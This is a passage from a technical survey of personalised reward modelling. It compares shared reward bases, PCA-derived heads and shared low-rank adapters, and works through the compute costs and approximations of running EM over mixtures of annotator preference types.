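Let $R_1, \dots, R_B$ be $B$ basis rewards, each with its own vector of weights $v_b$ on the shared features. Type $k$'s reward is

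$$r_k(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} c_{kb}\, R_b(x,y), \qquad R_b(x,y) = v_b \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Once the basis exists, adding a type takes $B$ numbers instead of 4,096. Suppose the basis rewards are quality and formality. A type that likes formal answers might have coefficients (1, 0.5), one that likes casual answers (1, −0.5), and one that doesn't care about formality (1, 0).

Sharing reward bases saves very little storage, because five complete heads have only 20,480 weights in total. The more important benefit is that each type needs less data. A complete head could probably memorise the 5,000 comparisons of a type with a 5% share, but three coefficients can't.

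A shared basis restricts the types only if there are fewer basis rewards than types ($B < K$). Five heads span at most five directions, so five basis rewards with unrestricted coefficients can reproduce any five heads, which makes the model equivalent to one with separate heads. With few types, the basis must therefore be very small to have any effect.

To fit the mixture, stack the vectors $v_b$ as the rows of a matrix $V$. With frozen features, the M-step is

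$$\min_{V,\,c_1,\dots,c_K} \; -\sum_i \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log \sigma\big(c_k \cdot V\delta_{ij}\big)$$

and the gradients of this loss are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c_k} = -\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j (1-p_{ijk})\, V\delta_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial V} = -\sum_i \sum_j \Big(\sum_k \gamma_{ik}(1-p_{ijk})\, c_k\Big)\delta_{ij}^{\top}$$

The responsibilities determine how much each annotator contributes to $c_k$, but every comparison contributes to the basis $V$ with a total weight of one. A majority annotator who prefers the better of two answers therefore improves the quality reward that the smallest type also uses. The problem is no longer jointly convex in $V$ and the coefficients, but it is convex in each with the other fixed, so the developer can alternate between optimizing them.

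### LoRe: a separate mix for every user

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) drops the types and gives each user their own coefficients. These are non-negative and sum to one, so each user's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards. A mixture with $K = B$ types is the special case in which each user has all their weight on one basis reward.

A user halfway between two corners differs from a user with responsibilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose one basis reward favours the formal answer by 2 and the other favours the casual answer by 2. A user at the midpoint has a reward gap of 0 and will always choose at random. In a mixture, a user with responsibilities of 0.5 has a strong taste that hasn't been identified yet. One formal choice raises the responsibility of the formal type to 0.88 and the predicted probability of another formal choice to 79%.

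Bose and colleagues fit the basis and the users' coefficients together by gradient descent, on 4,096 frozen features from an existing reward model. Cross-validation picks $B$ from values between 2 and 50. For a new user, they freeze the basis and fit only the coefficients. They compared this with a single Bradley-Terry head and two earlier personalised methods. VPL uses an encoder to turn a user's choices into a hidden code, which the reward network takes as input, and PAL describes each user as a blend of prototype users. The table gives accuracy on new users:

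| Data | Comparisons per new user | Single head | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse users | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM users are simulated in a way that suits LoRe. Each user's score for an answer is a weighted average of the scores from ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In the most diverse setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one model, so the users are effectively ten discrete types. An ordinary mixture fitted by EM would have been an obvious baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one.

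The other two datasets come from real people. On the Reddit summaries, with 20 workers for training and 20 new ones, LoRe gains 2.4 points over the single head. On PRISM, which collected conversations with participants from 75 countries, it gains ten points and does as well on new users as on training users. That gain is surprisingly large for about four comparisons per user. Testing the same basis with equal coefficients for everyone would show how much of it comes from personalisation and how much from a better general reward. Bose and colleagues ran VPL and PAL with their original hyperparameters, so better-tuned versions might come closer to LoRe.

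LoRe also has a DPO version, in which each basis reward is the implicit reward of a separate policy. A new user still requires only $B$ numbers, but the basis now consists of $B$ language models.

### Principal components as basis rewards

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) get a basis without training any heads. To build their Decomposed Reward Models, they compute the feature difference $\delta$ between the chosen and the rejected answer for each of 550,000 comparisons, then apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction becomes a head. Its sign is arbitrary, so a head that captures formality could either reward or penalize formal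 answers.

For each new preference, Luo and colleagues used HyRe to weight the top 100 heads, with 15 labelled choices per category on RewardBench and 5 per attribute on RPR. They ran the same procedure on 100 random heads, which is a very useful control:

| Heads | RewardBench, 2B backbone | RewardBench, 8B | RPR, 2B | RPR, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 73.3% | 87.1% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
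| Random, uniform | 78.7% | 85.7% | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Random, Gaussian | 78.6% | 86.8% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Principal components | 81.4% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 93.1% |

With the 2-billion-parameter backbone, the uniform random heads achieve about 70% of the principal components' gain over the single head on both RewardBench and RPR. The Gaussian random heads achieve about 65% on RewardBench but only 31% on RPR. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using a few labelled choices, which the single head never does. The principal components add some further improvement, especially with the larger backbone on RPR.

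The theoretical case for PCA is weaker. Luo and colleagues centre the differences to have mean zero, then argue that the Bradley-Terry objective leads to approximately the same directions as PCA. But near zero, $\log \sigma(t)$ is about $-\log 2 + t/2 - t^2/8$. With a mean of zero, the linear term averages out and the quadratic term penalises variance, so the objective favours the directions that vary least. PCA is better understood as a heuristic for finding directions along which answers differ a lot. It also treats a feature that nobody cares about in much the same way as one that splits annotators evenly, because in both cases the chosen answer has more of the feature half the time. Only data on who made each choice can separate the two cases.

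A mixture on this basis is simple to fit because PCA doesn't depend on the responsibilities, so it runs only once. Each M-step is a convex problem consisting of $K$ weighted logistic regressions with 100 coefficients each. A regression with so few coefficients is unlikely to memorise the data of a type with 5,000 comparisons.

### Adapters with a common output factor

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, share an adapter's output matrix between users, while each user keeps an input matrix of their own. They write user $i$'s update as $BW_i$, with $B$ common to everyone. In the notation for types, with $B_{\text{sh}}$ for the common matrix, a layer computes

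$$h = Wu + s\,B_{\text{sh}}A_k u$$

All types can add the same vectors to a layer's output because they share $B_{\text{sh}}$, but each type's own $A_k$ determines which inputs trigger those additions. In a mixture, the responsibilities weight the updates to $A_k$, while $B_{\text{sh}}$ trains on every comparison using the sum of the gradients from all types.

The saving is much smaller than for heads. A rank-16 adapter in the running example has 22.0 million parameters in its output matrices and 19.9 million in its input matrices. Five separate adapters have 210 million parameters in total, and sharing one set of output matrices between them reduces this to 122 million. A small type still has 19.9 million parameters of its own to fit to its 5,000 comparisons. Training takes about as long as with independent adapters.

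Liu and colleagues prove an error bound in which data from all users help estimate the common matrix, but each user's own matrix depends on that user's data alone. The bound assumes that rewards change smoothly with the parameters, that the updates are bounded in size, and that the data are sufficient to estimate differences between reward functions. If no exact common matrix exists, the bound still holds, but it includes a term $b_i$ for user $i$ that more data doesn't reduce. This term is the squared distance between that user's ideal update and its counterpart in the best low-rank approximation to all users' updates.

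The experiment used the five workers with the most comparisons in the Reddit summaries data, with 5,373 training comparisons each. The adapters had rank 32 and changed only the query and key matrices. With a common output matrix, average accuracy on Llama 3 8B was 74.65%, compared with 73.25% for the previous best method. On GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, it was 66.93%, compared with 66.13%. With 6,190 test comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the gain on GPT-J in particular could be chance. The worker behind each comparison was known, so the method did not have to infer which preferences belonged together.

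Two practical findings could carry over to a mixture. First, the best versions began by training one adapter on everyone's data, for 0.3 of three epochs on Llama and two of the three on GPT-J. Second, sharing the output matrix worked better than sharing the input matrix for all five workers on both models, although earlier work on other tasks had found that input matrices are more similar than output matrices.

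### A short vector between two shared factors

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, share both matrices and put a user-specific vector $z_u$ between them:

$$\Delta W_u = B_{\text{sh}}\,\mathrm{diag}(z_u)\,A_{\text{sh}}$$

Each entry of $z_u$ scales one input-output pair of the adapter. Every layer uses the same vector, so at rank 16 each new user needs only 16 numbers. This is the closest adapter equivalent of basis rewards, but the final reward is not linear in $z_u$ because the corrections pass through many non-linear layers.

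An encoder infers $z_u$ from a few examples of what the user wants, and a penalty keeps it from storing irrelevant details of those examples. Chen and colleagues tested this on text generation, not on rewards. With one example per user on PRISM, the generated text scored 0.308 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the desired answer, compared with 0.284 for an ordinary adapter fitted to that example. On HiCUPID, a benchmark of conversations with an assistant, the ROUGE-1 score was 0.416 with either one or eight examples, while a separate score for personalised content rose from 5.95 to 6.24. The flat overlap score suggests that much of the benefit comes from the shared adapter, though giving a user someone else's vector made the results worse.

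A mixture would replace the encoder with $K$ learned vectors $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The responsibilities would weight the updates to these vectors, and both matrices would train on all the data. None of the experiments tests this design. It looks attractive for small types, because 5,000 comparisons are plenty to fit the 16 numbers in a type's vector.

### How much private adapters have in common

Researchers can measure whether users need the same corrections. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) did so in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, using Llama 2 7B adapters trained separately for each user. From one group of users, they computed 32 common output directions for each adapted matrix, out of a possible 4,096. They then measured what share of other users' updates, by squared size, lay within those directions. A random set of 32 directions would capture 0.8%.

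Adapters for the same task could resemble each other even if the users had nothing in common. To control for this, Sui and colleagues shuffled the training examples into fake users with the same amounts of data, trained adapters for them, and computed the directions again:

| Task | Directions from real users | Directions from fake users | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films | 54.1% | 37.7% | 16.4 |
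| Categorising news | 62.1% | 41.1% | 21.0 |
| Writing paper titles | 67.9% | 53.6% | 14.3 |
| Paraphrasing tweets | 62.0% | 46.2% | 15.8 |

Real users' directions capture 14.3 to 21.0 percentage points more than fake users' directions, which is good evidence that people's adapters share some personal structure. But the fake users' directions already capture two thirds to four fifths as much as the real ones, so most of the overlap has little to do with how people differ. The adapters also learned personalised text tasks rather than rewards, so the result makes a common output matrix more plausible for reward models but doesn't test it. And a third or more of each update lies outside the common directions, and that part could matter a great deal for ranking answers.

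Sui and colleagues then built LINEUP, which has a bank of 32 shared low-rank factors. It selects four of them based on the user's history and current request, and makes a further correction using eight numbers fitted for each user. On film tagging, its accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 61.9% for private adapters with 4.19 million parameters per user. Without the eight numbers, its accuracy was still 63.4%. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines one shared adapter with a small set of learned vectors for each user.

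Such a bank would not save storage for a mixture with five types, because LINEUP takes less space than private adapters only with 17 or more users. At 1,024 users, LINEUP takes 151 MB and private adapters take 8.6 GB.

### A small type outside the common span

Sharing reward bases or adapter factors works when the types differ in only a few directions and the shared parts include all of them. The shared parts may miss the direction that distinguishes a small type with an unusual preference, because they are learned mostly from other people's data.

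Suppose every user's correction to the general reward is a combination of accuracy, formality and citations. 95% of users want more accuracy, with strength 1, and are evenly split on formality, with strengths of 0.3 and −0.3. The other 5% care only about citations, with strength 1. The average squared strength is 0.95 for accuracy, 0.95 × 0.3² = 0.086 for formality and 0.05 for citations. The best two-direction basis under the squared-error criterion in Liu and colleagues' analysis therefore consists of accuracy and formality. It includes a mild disagreement within the majority but omits citations, the only thing the minority wants, so $b_i$ is the whole correction for those users.

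If the shared basis can't express a preference for citations, no choice of coefficients produces a citation type. EM makes this hard to notice because the E-step spreads the annotators who prefer citations across the other types. Average accuracy barely changes, since only 5% of annotators are affected.

A third basis reward would solve the problem here. So would giving each type equal weight when fitting the basis, if the types are already known. The three types (formal, casual and citations) would then contribute average squared strengths of 0.67 for accuracy, 0.06 for formality and 0.33 for citations, and the basis would keep citations. A safer design adds a private remainder to each type's head:

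$$r_k(x,y) = \sum_b c_{kb} R_b(x,y) + e_k \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

A penalty on the size of the remainder $e_k$ keeps it near zero unless the type's comparisons give strong evidence for a larger value. If including $e_k$ improves accuracy on held-out comparisons, part of the type's preference lies outside the common span. For adapters, the equivalent is to add a small private adapter to the shared factors.

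The maths results of Mukherjee and colleagues are consistent with this, since their shared layer is in effect a common basis and it helped only the smaller minorities. But none of these experiments includes a small hidden type with a preference that no other type has.

### Continuous weights instead of types

If users vary gradually and don't form real clusters, a type is only a rough summary of the people near it. With a shared basis, a developer can skip types and fit coefficients for each user, as LoRe does. This needs no E-step, because a user's coefficients are ordinary parameters that training updates whenever that user's comparisons appear in a batch.

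Estimating a user's coefficients requires enough comparisons from that user. Suppose the two answers in each pair differ by 1 on a basis reward and the choices are close to even. Each choice then contributes about 0.25 units of statistical information about the user's coefficient, so the standard error is about 0.28 after fifty choices and 1 after four. Fifty choices are enough to distinguish coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5, but four are not, unless restrictions like LoRe's or a prior from other users supply the missing information. With only one anonymous comparison per user, individual coefficients cannot be estimated.

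The developer must also be able to use continuous weights. A system that generates several answers and picks the best can rerank them with each user's own reward. Training a separate policy for every user is impractical, but Bose and colleagues point to methods that train one policy per basis reward and combine them for any set of weights. Types are still useful for training one policy that protects the worst-off group, as Chakraborty and colleagues do. A type averages over many people, whereas the worst-off individual may just be someone whose coefficients are badly estimated.

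A developer can also combine the two approaches by fitting continuous coefficients first and then looking at how they are distributed. Tight clusters suggest discrete types, and their centres are natural starting values for $c_1, \dots, c_K$. An even spread suggests that any number of types would be arbitrary. Neither approach lets a person's weights change with the request, which may be a limitation. When Sui and colleagues measured which of eight common directions helped on each request, differences between requests from the same user accounted for 83% of the variation in film tagging and 61% in news.

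## The cost of recomputing responsibilities over the whole dataset

In the running example, a full E-step runs all 200,000 answers through the network under each of the five preference types, and the next M-step makes the results outdated. The amount of computation this takes depends on what the types share, because some designs let the developer store and reuse nearly all of the results and others almost none.

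### From rewards to responsibilities

The computation has four steps:

1. For every comparison, run the prompt with each of the two answers through type $k$'s reward function. This needs only forward passes, with no gradients.
2. Subtract the losing answer's reward from the winning answer's, and convert the gap to a log-probability, $\log p_{ijk} = -\log(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of each annotator's comparisons, and add the log of the mixture weight: $a_{ik} = \log \eta_k + \sum_j \log p_{ijk}$.
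4. Normalise over the types: $\gamma_{ik} = \exp\big(a_{ik} - \log \sum_l e^{a_{il}}\big)$.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, but avoids numbers too small for the computer to represent. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, the product of 25 probabilities of 0.5 rounds to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens with 150 such probabilities. If all five products are zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

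Exponentiating the sums in step 4 would bring the problem back, so the standard method, log-sum-exp, first subtracts the largest value:

$$\log \sum_l e^{a_{il}} = M_i + \log \sum_l e^{a_{il} - M_i}, \qquad M_i = \max_l a_{il}$$

*Robust Deep Mixture Models* (2026) computes responsibilities the same way for a purely statistical mixture. Suppose an annotator's five values are −28, −30, −33, −35 and −40. Subtracting the largest, −28, gives 0, −2, −5, −7 and −12, and their exponentials add up to 1.143. The first type's responsibility is 1/1.143 = 0.87, and the second type's is 0.12.

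The log-probabilities have to be summed, not averaged. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns each user to whichever of two language models has the lower perplexity on that user's dialogues. Perplexity depends on the average log-probability per token, but averaging does no harm there because both models score the same text and the assignment is hard. With soft assignment, averaging would remove most of the evidence. Dividing the five values above by fifty, the annotator's number of comparisons, lowers the first type's responsibility from 0.87 to 0.22, barely above an equal share.

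### Eleven GPU-hours for five types

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. One pass over the running example therefore takes

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^8) = 3.2 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, and five types take $1.6 \times 10^{19}$. On GPUs that sustain 400 trillion operations a second, that is 2.2 GPU-hours for one type and 11.1 for five, or about 20 seconds per annotator. Assigning a new user to a type after training, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with their test users, takes the same computation.

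This count leaves out the part of attention that computes interactions between tokens, which grows with the length of the text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, puts this extra work at about $T/8D$ of the rest, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $D$ is the size of the hidden vector. With 1,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, it adds about 3%.

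A developer can reduce the computation in the pass without approximation by processing each prompt once instead of once per answer. In most language models, the intermediate results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the prompt's results are identical for both answers. If the prompt makes up half of each 1,000-token sequence, the model processes 1,500 tokens per comparison instead of 2,000, which saves a quarter of the computation. The figures below don't include this saving.

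### The E-step compared with the M-step

Training on an example takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so a full E-step adds a third to the computation of an M-step that makes one pass over the data.

Adapters reduce the M-step's computation by about a third. For an $N \times N$ matrix with a rank-$R$ adapter, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts $2N^2 + 6NR$ multiply-adds per token, compared with $3N^2$ for full fine-tuning. The E-step gets no such saving because it computes no gradients, and as Sebastian Raschka notes in a comparison of the two methods, every forward pass still runs the base model's large matrix products. The E-step therefore takes the same computation as before, which is about half that of the M-step with adapters.

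| Design with five types | M-step, one epoch | Full E-step | E-step relative to M-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies, soft assignment | 33.3 GPU-hours | 11.1 GPU-hours | 33% |
| Full copies, hard assignment | 6.7 | 11.1 | 167% |
| Adapters in all layers, soft assignment | 22.2 | 11.1 | 50% |
| Heads on a trainable backbone | 6.7 | 2.2 | 33% |

Under hard assignment, the E-step takes most of the compute. Including five E-steps raises the earlier estimate from four hours to eleven hours on eight GPUs.

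The 15-minute DPO runs of Chidambaram and colleagues allow a rough check at a similar scale. If each run computed the reference model's log-probabilities as it went, it used as much compute as four forward passes, three for training and one for the reference model. Scoring the same data under four policies also takes four forward passes, provided the reference log-probabilities are already stored. An E-step would then add about 15 minutes for every hour of training, and five E-steps would add about 75 minutes to the five hours estimated earlier.

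These ratios assume that each M-step makes one pass over the data. If the M-step covers a fraction $f$ of the data, the E-step takes $1/(3f)$ times as much compute as the M-step under full fine-tuning and $1/(2f)$ times as much with adapters. For $f = 0.1$, the E-step takes about 3.3 and 5 times as much compute, respectively.

The total cost grows in proportion to the number of EM iterations. With training fixed at five epochs, the number of full E-steps changes the total as follows:

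| Full E-steps during five epochs | Full copies | Adapters in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 222 GPU-hours | 167 GPU-hours |
| 20 | 389 | 333 |
| 50 | 722 | 667 |

Adapters save a quarter of the computation with five E-steps but only 8% with fifty, because most of the computation is then scoring, which is the same in both designs.

The experiments by Chakraborty et al. and Chidambaram et al. used only four or five EM iterations, but types that are hard to separate could need many more.

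### What each design can store

When the heads sit on a frozen backbone, the final hidden vectors never change, so the developer computes them once. At 4,096 entries of two bytes each, the vectors for 200,000 answers take up 1.6 GB. Storing only the difference between the two answers in each comparison halves this. Every later E-step multiplies a 100,000 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 5 matrix, which takes 4 billion operations, or less than a second on a laptop. The developer can then run hundreds of EM iterations and try many starting points. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) runs EM with hard assignment on a fixed feature map until the clusters stop changing. This stopping rule could take a lot of compute if each iteration had to run a large network.

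If the backbone is trainable, every update changes the hidden vectors, so each E-step needs a new forward pass over the whole dataset. One pass still computes the hidden vectors for all five types.

**Adapters in the upper layers only.** If the first adapter is in layer 25 of 32, the outputs of layer 24 stay fixed, and the developer can store them. The upper layers need these outputs for every token, not just the last one, so storing them takes a thousand times as much space as storing the final hidden vectors. For 200 million tokens at 8,192 bytes each, that is 1.6 TB. With the outputs stored, running the five upper parts takes 2.8 GPU-hours per E-step. Without storage, the shared lower part adds 1.7, for a total of 4.4.

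Disk speed should not be a problem. One GPU would take 2.8 hours to process the 1.6 TB, so it would need to read only about 164 MB a second if it runs each batch through all five types before loading the next. The M-step can reuse the stored outputs, which saves another 1.7 GPU-hours per epoch. Whether the savings justify 1.6 TB of fast storage depends mostly on the number of iterations.

When each type has adapters in all layers or its own full copy of the model, almost no computation can be reused, because the hidden vectors differ between types from the first layer on and change after every M-step. Sharing one factor of the adapters across types doesn't help, because the other factor still differs.

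The weights stay fixed during an E-step, so the developer can avoid the slowdown that adapters cause by merging one type's adapter into the backbone, scoring all the answers, restoring the original weights and moving on to the next type. With 16-bit weights, merging changes the rewards slightly because rounding loses part of the adapter's correction.

In mixture DPO, the reference model never changes, so one pass over the data gives the reference log-probability of every answer. The 200,000 numbers take up 0.8 MB in 32-bit format. A coarser format would lose too much precision. An answer of several hundred tokens can have a log-probability near −400, where neighbouring values in bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format for training, are 2 apart. Storing the log-probabilities saves the developer, who still has to run each type's own policy over the dataset, 2.2 GPU-hours each time the reference model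 would otherwise be run too.

| Design | Stored | Size | First E-step | Each later E-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, frozen backbone | Final hidden vectors | 1.6 GB | 2.2 GPU-hours | Under a second |
| Heads, trainable backbone | Nothing | – | 2.2 | 2.2 GPU-hours |
| Adapters in the top 8 layers | Outputs of layer 24 | 1.6 TB | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Adapters in all layers, or full copies | Nothing | – | 11.1 | 11.1 |
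| Mixture DPO, adapters in all layers or full copies | Reference log-probabilities | 0.8 MB | 13.3 | 11.1 |

The approximations below therefore matter mainly for the last two rows. Minibatch and incremental EM avoid the separate E-step by using the forward passes that training already makes.

### Scoring fewer comparisons per annotator

The developer can score a random sample of each annotator's comparisons instead of all fifty. Scoring ten reduces the compute from 11.1 to 2.2 GPU-hours, but the developer then computes the responsibilities from a fifth of the evidence.

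To see how much accuracy this loses, take two equally common types with opposite tastes. Suppose that on every comparison each type chooses its own favourite answer 60% of the time, and that the reward functions have learned this correctly. An annotator who chooses type B's favourites more often than type A's looks like type B, whatever their real type. The table also gives the result for types that choose their favourites 70% of the time, counting ties as half an error:

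| Comparisons scored | GPU-hours, running example | Wrong likeliest type, 60% | Wrong likeliest type, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 5.6 | 15% | 2% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 27% | 10% |

Sampling is therefore fairly safe when types differ strongly, but it does serious damage when they differ only a little. The developer doesn't know in advance which case applies.

Multiplying the sum of ten log-probabilities by five, to match the scale of a sum of fifty, makes soft assignments overconfident. With hard assignment it changes little, apart from the weight of the evidence relative to the mixture weights. If six of ten choices match type A and four match type B, the 60% example gives A a responsibility of 0.69, which is correct for ten comparisons. Multiplying by five raises it to 0.98. A type B annotator who happened to make those ten choices would then contribute almost nothing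 to training type B's reward function. Without the scaling, the error is milder. Responsibilities are less decisive, so each reward function trains on more of the other types' data.

Choosing the most informative comparisons works better than random sampling, but the choice must not depend on which answer won. Suppose type A gives an answer a 90% chance of winning and type B gives it 50%. The log of the ratio between the two types' probabilities is 0.59 in A's favour if the answer wins and 1.61 in B's favour if it loses. A rule that keeps the comparisons with the largest log-ratios would therefore keep losses more often than wins, making type A annotators look like type B. Ranking comparisons by the difference between the types' predictions, without using the outcome, avoids this bias.

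### Skipping settled annotators and unlikely types

After a few iterations, many annotators have one responsibility close to 1 that hardly changes. The developer can keep those annotators' old responsibilities and score only the rest. If 80% have settled, the E-step takes 2.2 GPU-hours instead of 11.1, and it still computes each remaining annotator's responsibilities exactly, using all fifty comparisons.

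The error here is that a settled annotator cannot move to another type when the types change. A responsibility of 0.99 is also easier to reverse than it seems, since it corresponds to a log-ratio of 4.6 between two types. If the next M-step shifts the log-ratio by 0.1 per comparison, as when the probability of each of the annotator's choices under the other type rises from 50% to 55%, fifty comparisons shift it by 5 and the responsibility falls to 0.40. Annotators with many comparisons settle sooner, but small changes in the reward functions also move them more easily. Occasionally recomputing all the responsibilities would catch those who should have moved.

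A related way to reduce compute is to score each annotator under only the most likely types. With two of five types, the E-step takes 4.4 GPU-hours. *Truncated Variational Expectation Maximization* (2016) does this for models with far too many hidden states to sum over. If the omitted types have a combined responsibility of $\varepsilon$, the lower bound on that annotator's log-likelihood is below the true value by $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$. This gap is 0.01 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, but 0.69 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The developer cannot compute the current $\varepsilon$ without scoring the omitted types, so this method also needs an occasional full pass, especially when a small type's reward function has recently improved.

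Skipping annotators preserves EM's guarantee that an update never lowers the bound on the log-likelihood. Any responsibilities that sum to one give a valid lower bound, even if they are old. Updating some annotators exactly can only raise it, and so can a successful M-step. McCarthy, in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, credits Radford Neal and Geoffrey Hinton's 1998 paper with the first formal treatment of such partial E-steps. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for their leak, which deliberately alters the responsibilities. With fixed mixture weights, a version of the bound restricted to leaky responsibilities never gets worse.

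If the E-step uses only a sample of the comparisons, the bound can fall, because responsibilities based on ten new scores can fit the full fifty comparisons worse than the old responsibilities did.

### Refreshing every few epochs

The simplest way to reduce compute is to run the E-step less often. Running a full E-step every three epochs takes an average of 3.7 GPU-hours per epoch instead of 11.1. This is still EM, with a longer M-step, and the bound still cannot fall. But the reward functions spend more time fitting an old grouping of the annotators. A type with little data has more time to memorise the choices of annotators who belong to other types, which makes the next E-step more likely to leave them in the wrong type. This risk is greatest early in training, when the groups are least accurate, so it makes sense to run the E-step often at first and less often later.

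Shen and colleagues delayed refreshes when they trained MiCRo's gate on examples with context, although they did so for stability and not to save computation. They recomputed the target weights at the start of each of ten epochs and held them fixed in between. This is little evidence about delays in a full mixture, because the reward heads were frozen and only the gate's predictions could go out of date. The formula for the targets also divided each head's loss by a constant of 0.001 or less. At 0.001, a loss just 0.01 lower than another head's raises a head's relative weight by a factor of about 22,000, so the targets depended mostly on the frozen heads.

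A developer can test whether a refresh is due instead of following a fixed schedule. Computing exact responsibilities for a random 200 of the 2,000 annotators takes 1.1 GPU-hours. If the most likely type has changed for 5% of the sample since the last full E-step, the share in the whole dataset is probably between 2% and 8%. The sample can be too small to detect a problem in a minority type, since a type with a 5% share would have only about ten annotators in it. Sampling more heavily from annotators whom the last full E-step assigned to small types would make the test more sensitive to changes in those types' membership.

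## Minibatch, incremental and online EM

A full E-step runs a forward pass through the reward functions for every comparison, and the next M-step repeats these passes for training. Minibatch EM uses the same forward passes for both steps. It computes the responsibilities for a small batch, immediately updates the model, and moves on to the next batch. In the running example, this saves the 11 GPU-hours that a separate pass over the data takes.

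### One gradient for the likelihood and the M-step

The gradient formula from the first section takes only a few steps to derive. Write $P_{ik} = \prod_j p_{ijk}$, so that $L_i = \sum_k \eta_k P_{ik}$. The gradient of $\log L_i$ is the gradient of $L_i$ divided by $L_i$, and $\nabla P_{ik} = P_{ik} \nabla \log P_{ik}$. For the reward parameters, this gives

$$\nabla \log L_i = \frac{\sum_k \eta_k \nabla P_{ik}}{L_i} = \sum_k \frac{\eta_k P_{ik}}{L_i}\, \nabla \log P_{ik} = \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \nabla \log p_{ijk}$$

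By Bayes' rule, the fraction in the third expression equals the responsibility. Cappé and Moulines (2007), in *Online EM Algorithm for Latent Data Models*, call the general form of this result Fisher's identity. It holds for any model with a missing variable, provided we compute the responsibilities and the gradient at the same parameters.

The mixture weights follow the same pattern. If $\eta$ is the softmax of $K$ free numbers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, then

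$$\frac{\partial \log L_i}{\partial a_k} = \gamma_{ik} - \eta_k$$

Averaged over annotators, this is zero exactly when each weight equals the average responsibility, which is the usual M-step formula. If a gate predicts the weights from the prompt, replacing $\eta_k$ with $\eta_k(x)$ gives the gradient for training the gate to predict the responsibilities. The gate update in MoE-DPO therefore also follows the gradient of the mixture likelihood.

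### A training loop without a separate E-step

The loop below assumes that each batch contains all the comparisons of a few annotators:

```
for each batch of annotators:
    for each annotator i, comparison j and type k:
        gap = reward_k(prompt, winner) - reward_k(prompt, loser)
        logp[i,j,k] = log_sigmoid(gap)

    score[i,k] = log(eta[k]) + sum over j of logp[i,j,k]
    gamma[i,:] = softmax(score[i,:])
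    gamma = detach(gamma)        # treat as constants

    loss = - sum over i, j, k of gamma[i,k] * logp[i,j,k]
    take one optimiser step on the reward functions
    eta = (1 - rho) * eta + rho * (average of gamma over the batch)
```

With five full copies, an epoch takes 33 GPU-hours instead of 44, and with adapters in all layers it takes 22 instead of 33.

Detaching the responsibilities tells the software not to differentiate through them. Without this line, type $k$'s effective weight on annotator $i$'s comparisons changes from $\gamma_{ik}$ to

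$$\gamma_{ik}\Big(1 + \log P_{ik} - \sum_l \gamma_{il} \log P_{il}\Big)$$

In the three-choice example from the first section, the correct weights are 0.81 for type A and 0.19 for type B, but the formula gives 1.03 and −0.03. Training would then make the annotator's choices slightly less likely under type B's reward function, when it should make them a little more likely.

A developer can avoid this mistake by using $-\log \sum_k \eta_k P_{ik}$ as the loss and differentiating it automatically. The derivative of log-sum-exp is the softmax, so the backward pass weights each component's log-likelihood gradient by its responsibility.

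### Is direct optimisation unstable?

Bohne and colleagues warn that direct optimisation is unstable, but they report no experiment to support this. Fisher's identity gives a reason to doubt the warning, because direct optimisation and EM take the same gradient step when the responsibilities are computed from the current parameters.

For one comparison, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to type $k$'s reward gap is $\gamma_{ik}(1 - p_{ijk})$. Since the responsibilities sum to one, these derivatives add up to at most 1 over all types, the same bound as for an ordinary reward model.

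The responsibilities themselves can still swing widely after one update, because small shifts add up over an annotator's fifty comparisons. Fixed responsibilities prevent such swings during a long M-step. The price is an error in the gradient of

$$\sum_k \big(\gamma_{ik}^{\text{old}} - \gamma_{ik}^{\text{new}}\big) \nabla \log P_{ik}$$

relative to the gradient of the likelihood. EM can therefore be steadier than direct optimisation only if it takes several steps between refreshes. The algorithm of Bohne and colleagues recomputes responsibilities in every batch, so it gives up this advantage.

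Shen and colleagues minimise the mixture loss directly in MiCRo and report no instability in this stage. They use batches of four comparisons and accumulate gradients over eight batches before each update. This is a fairly mild test, because MiCRo trains only linear heads and a small gate on a frozen backbone, and its loss includes a penalty that keeps the gate's weights from becoming too uneven. Even so, it is better evidence than the unsupported warning.

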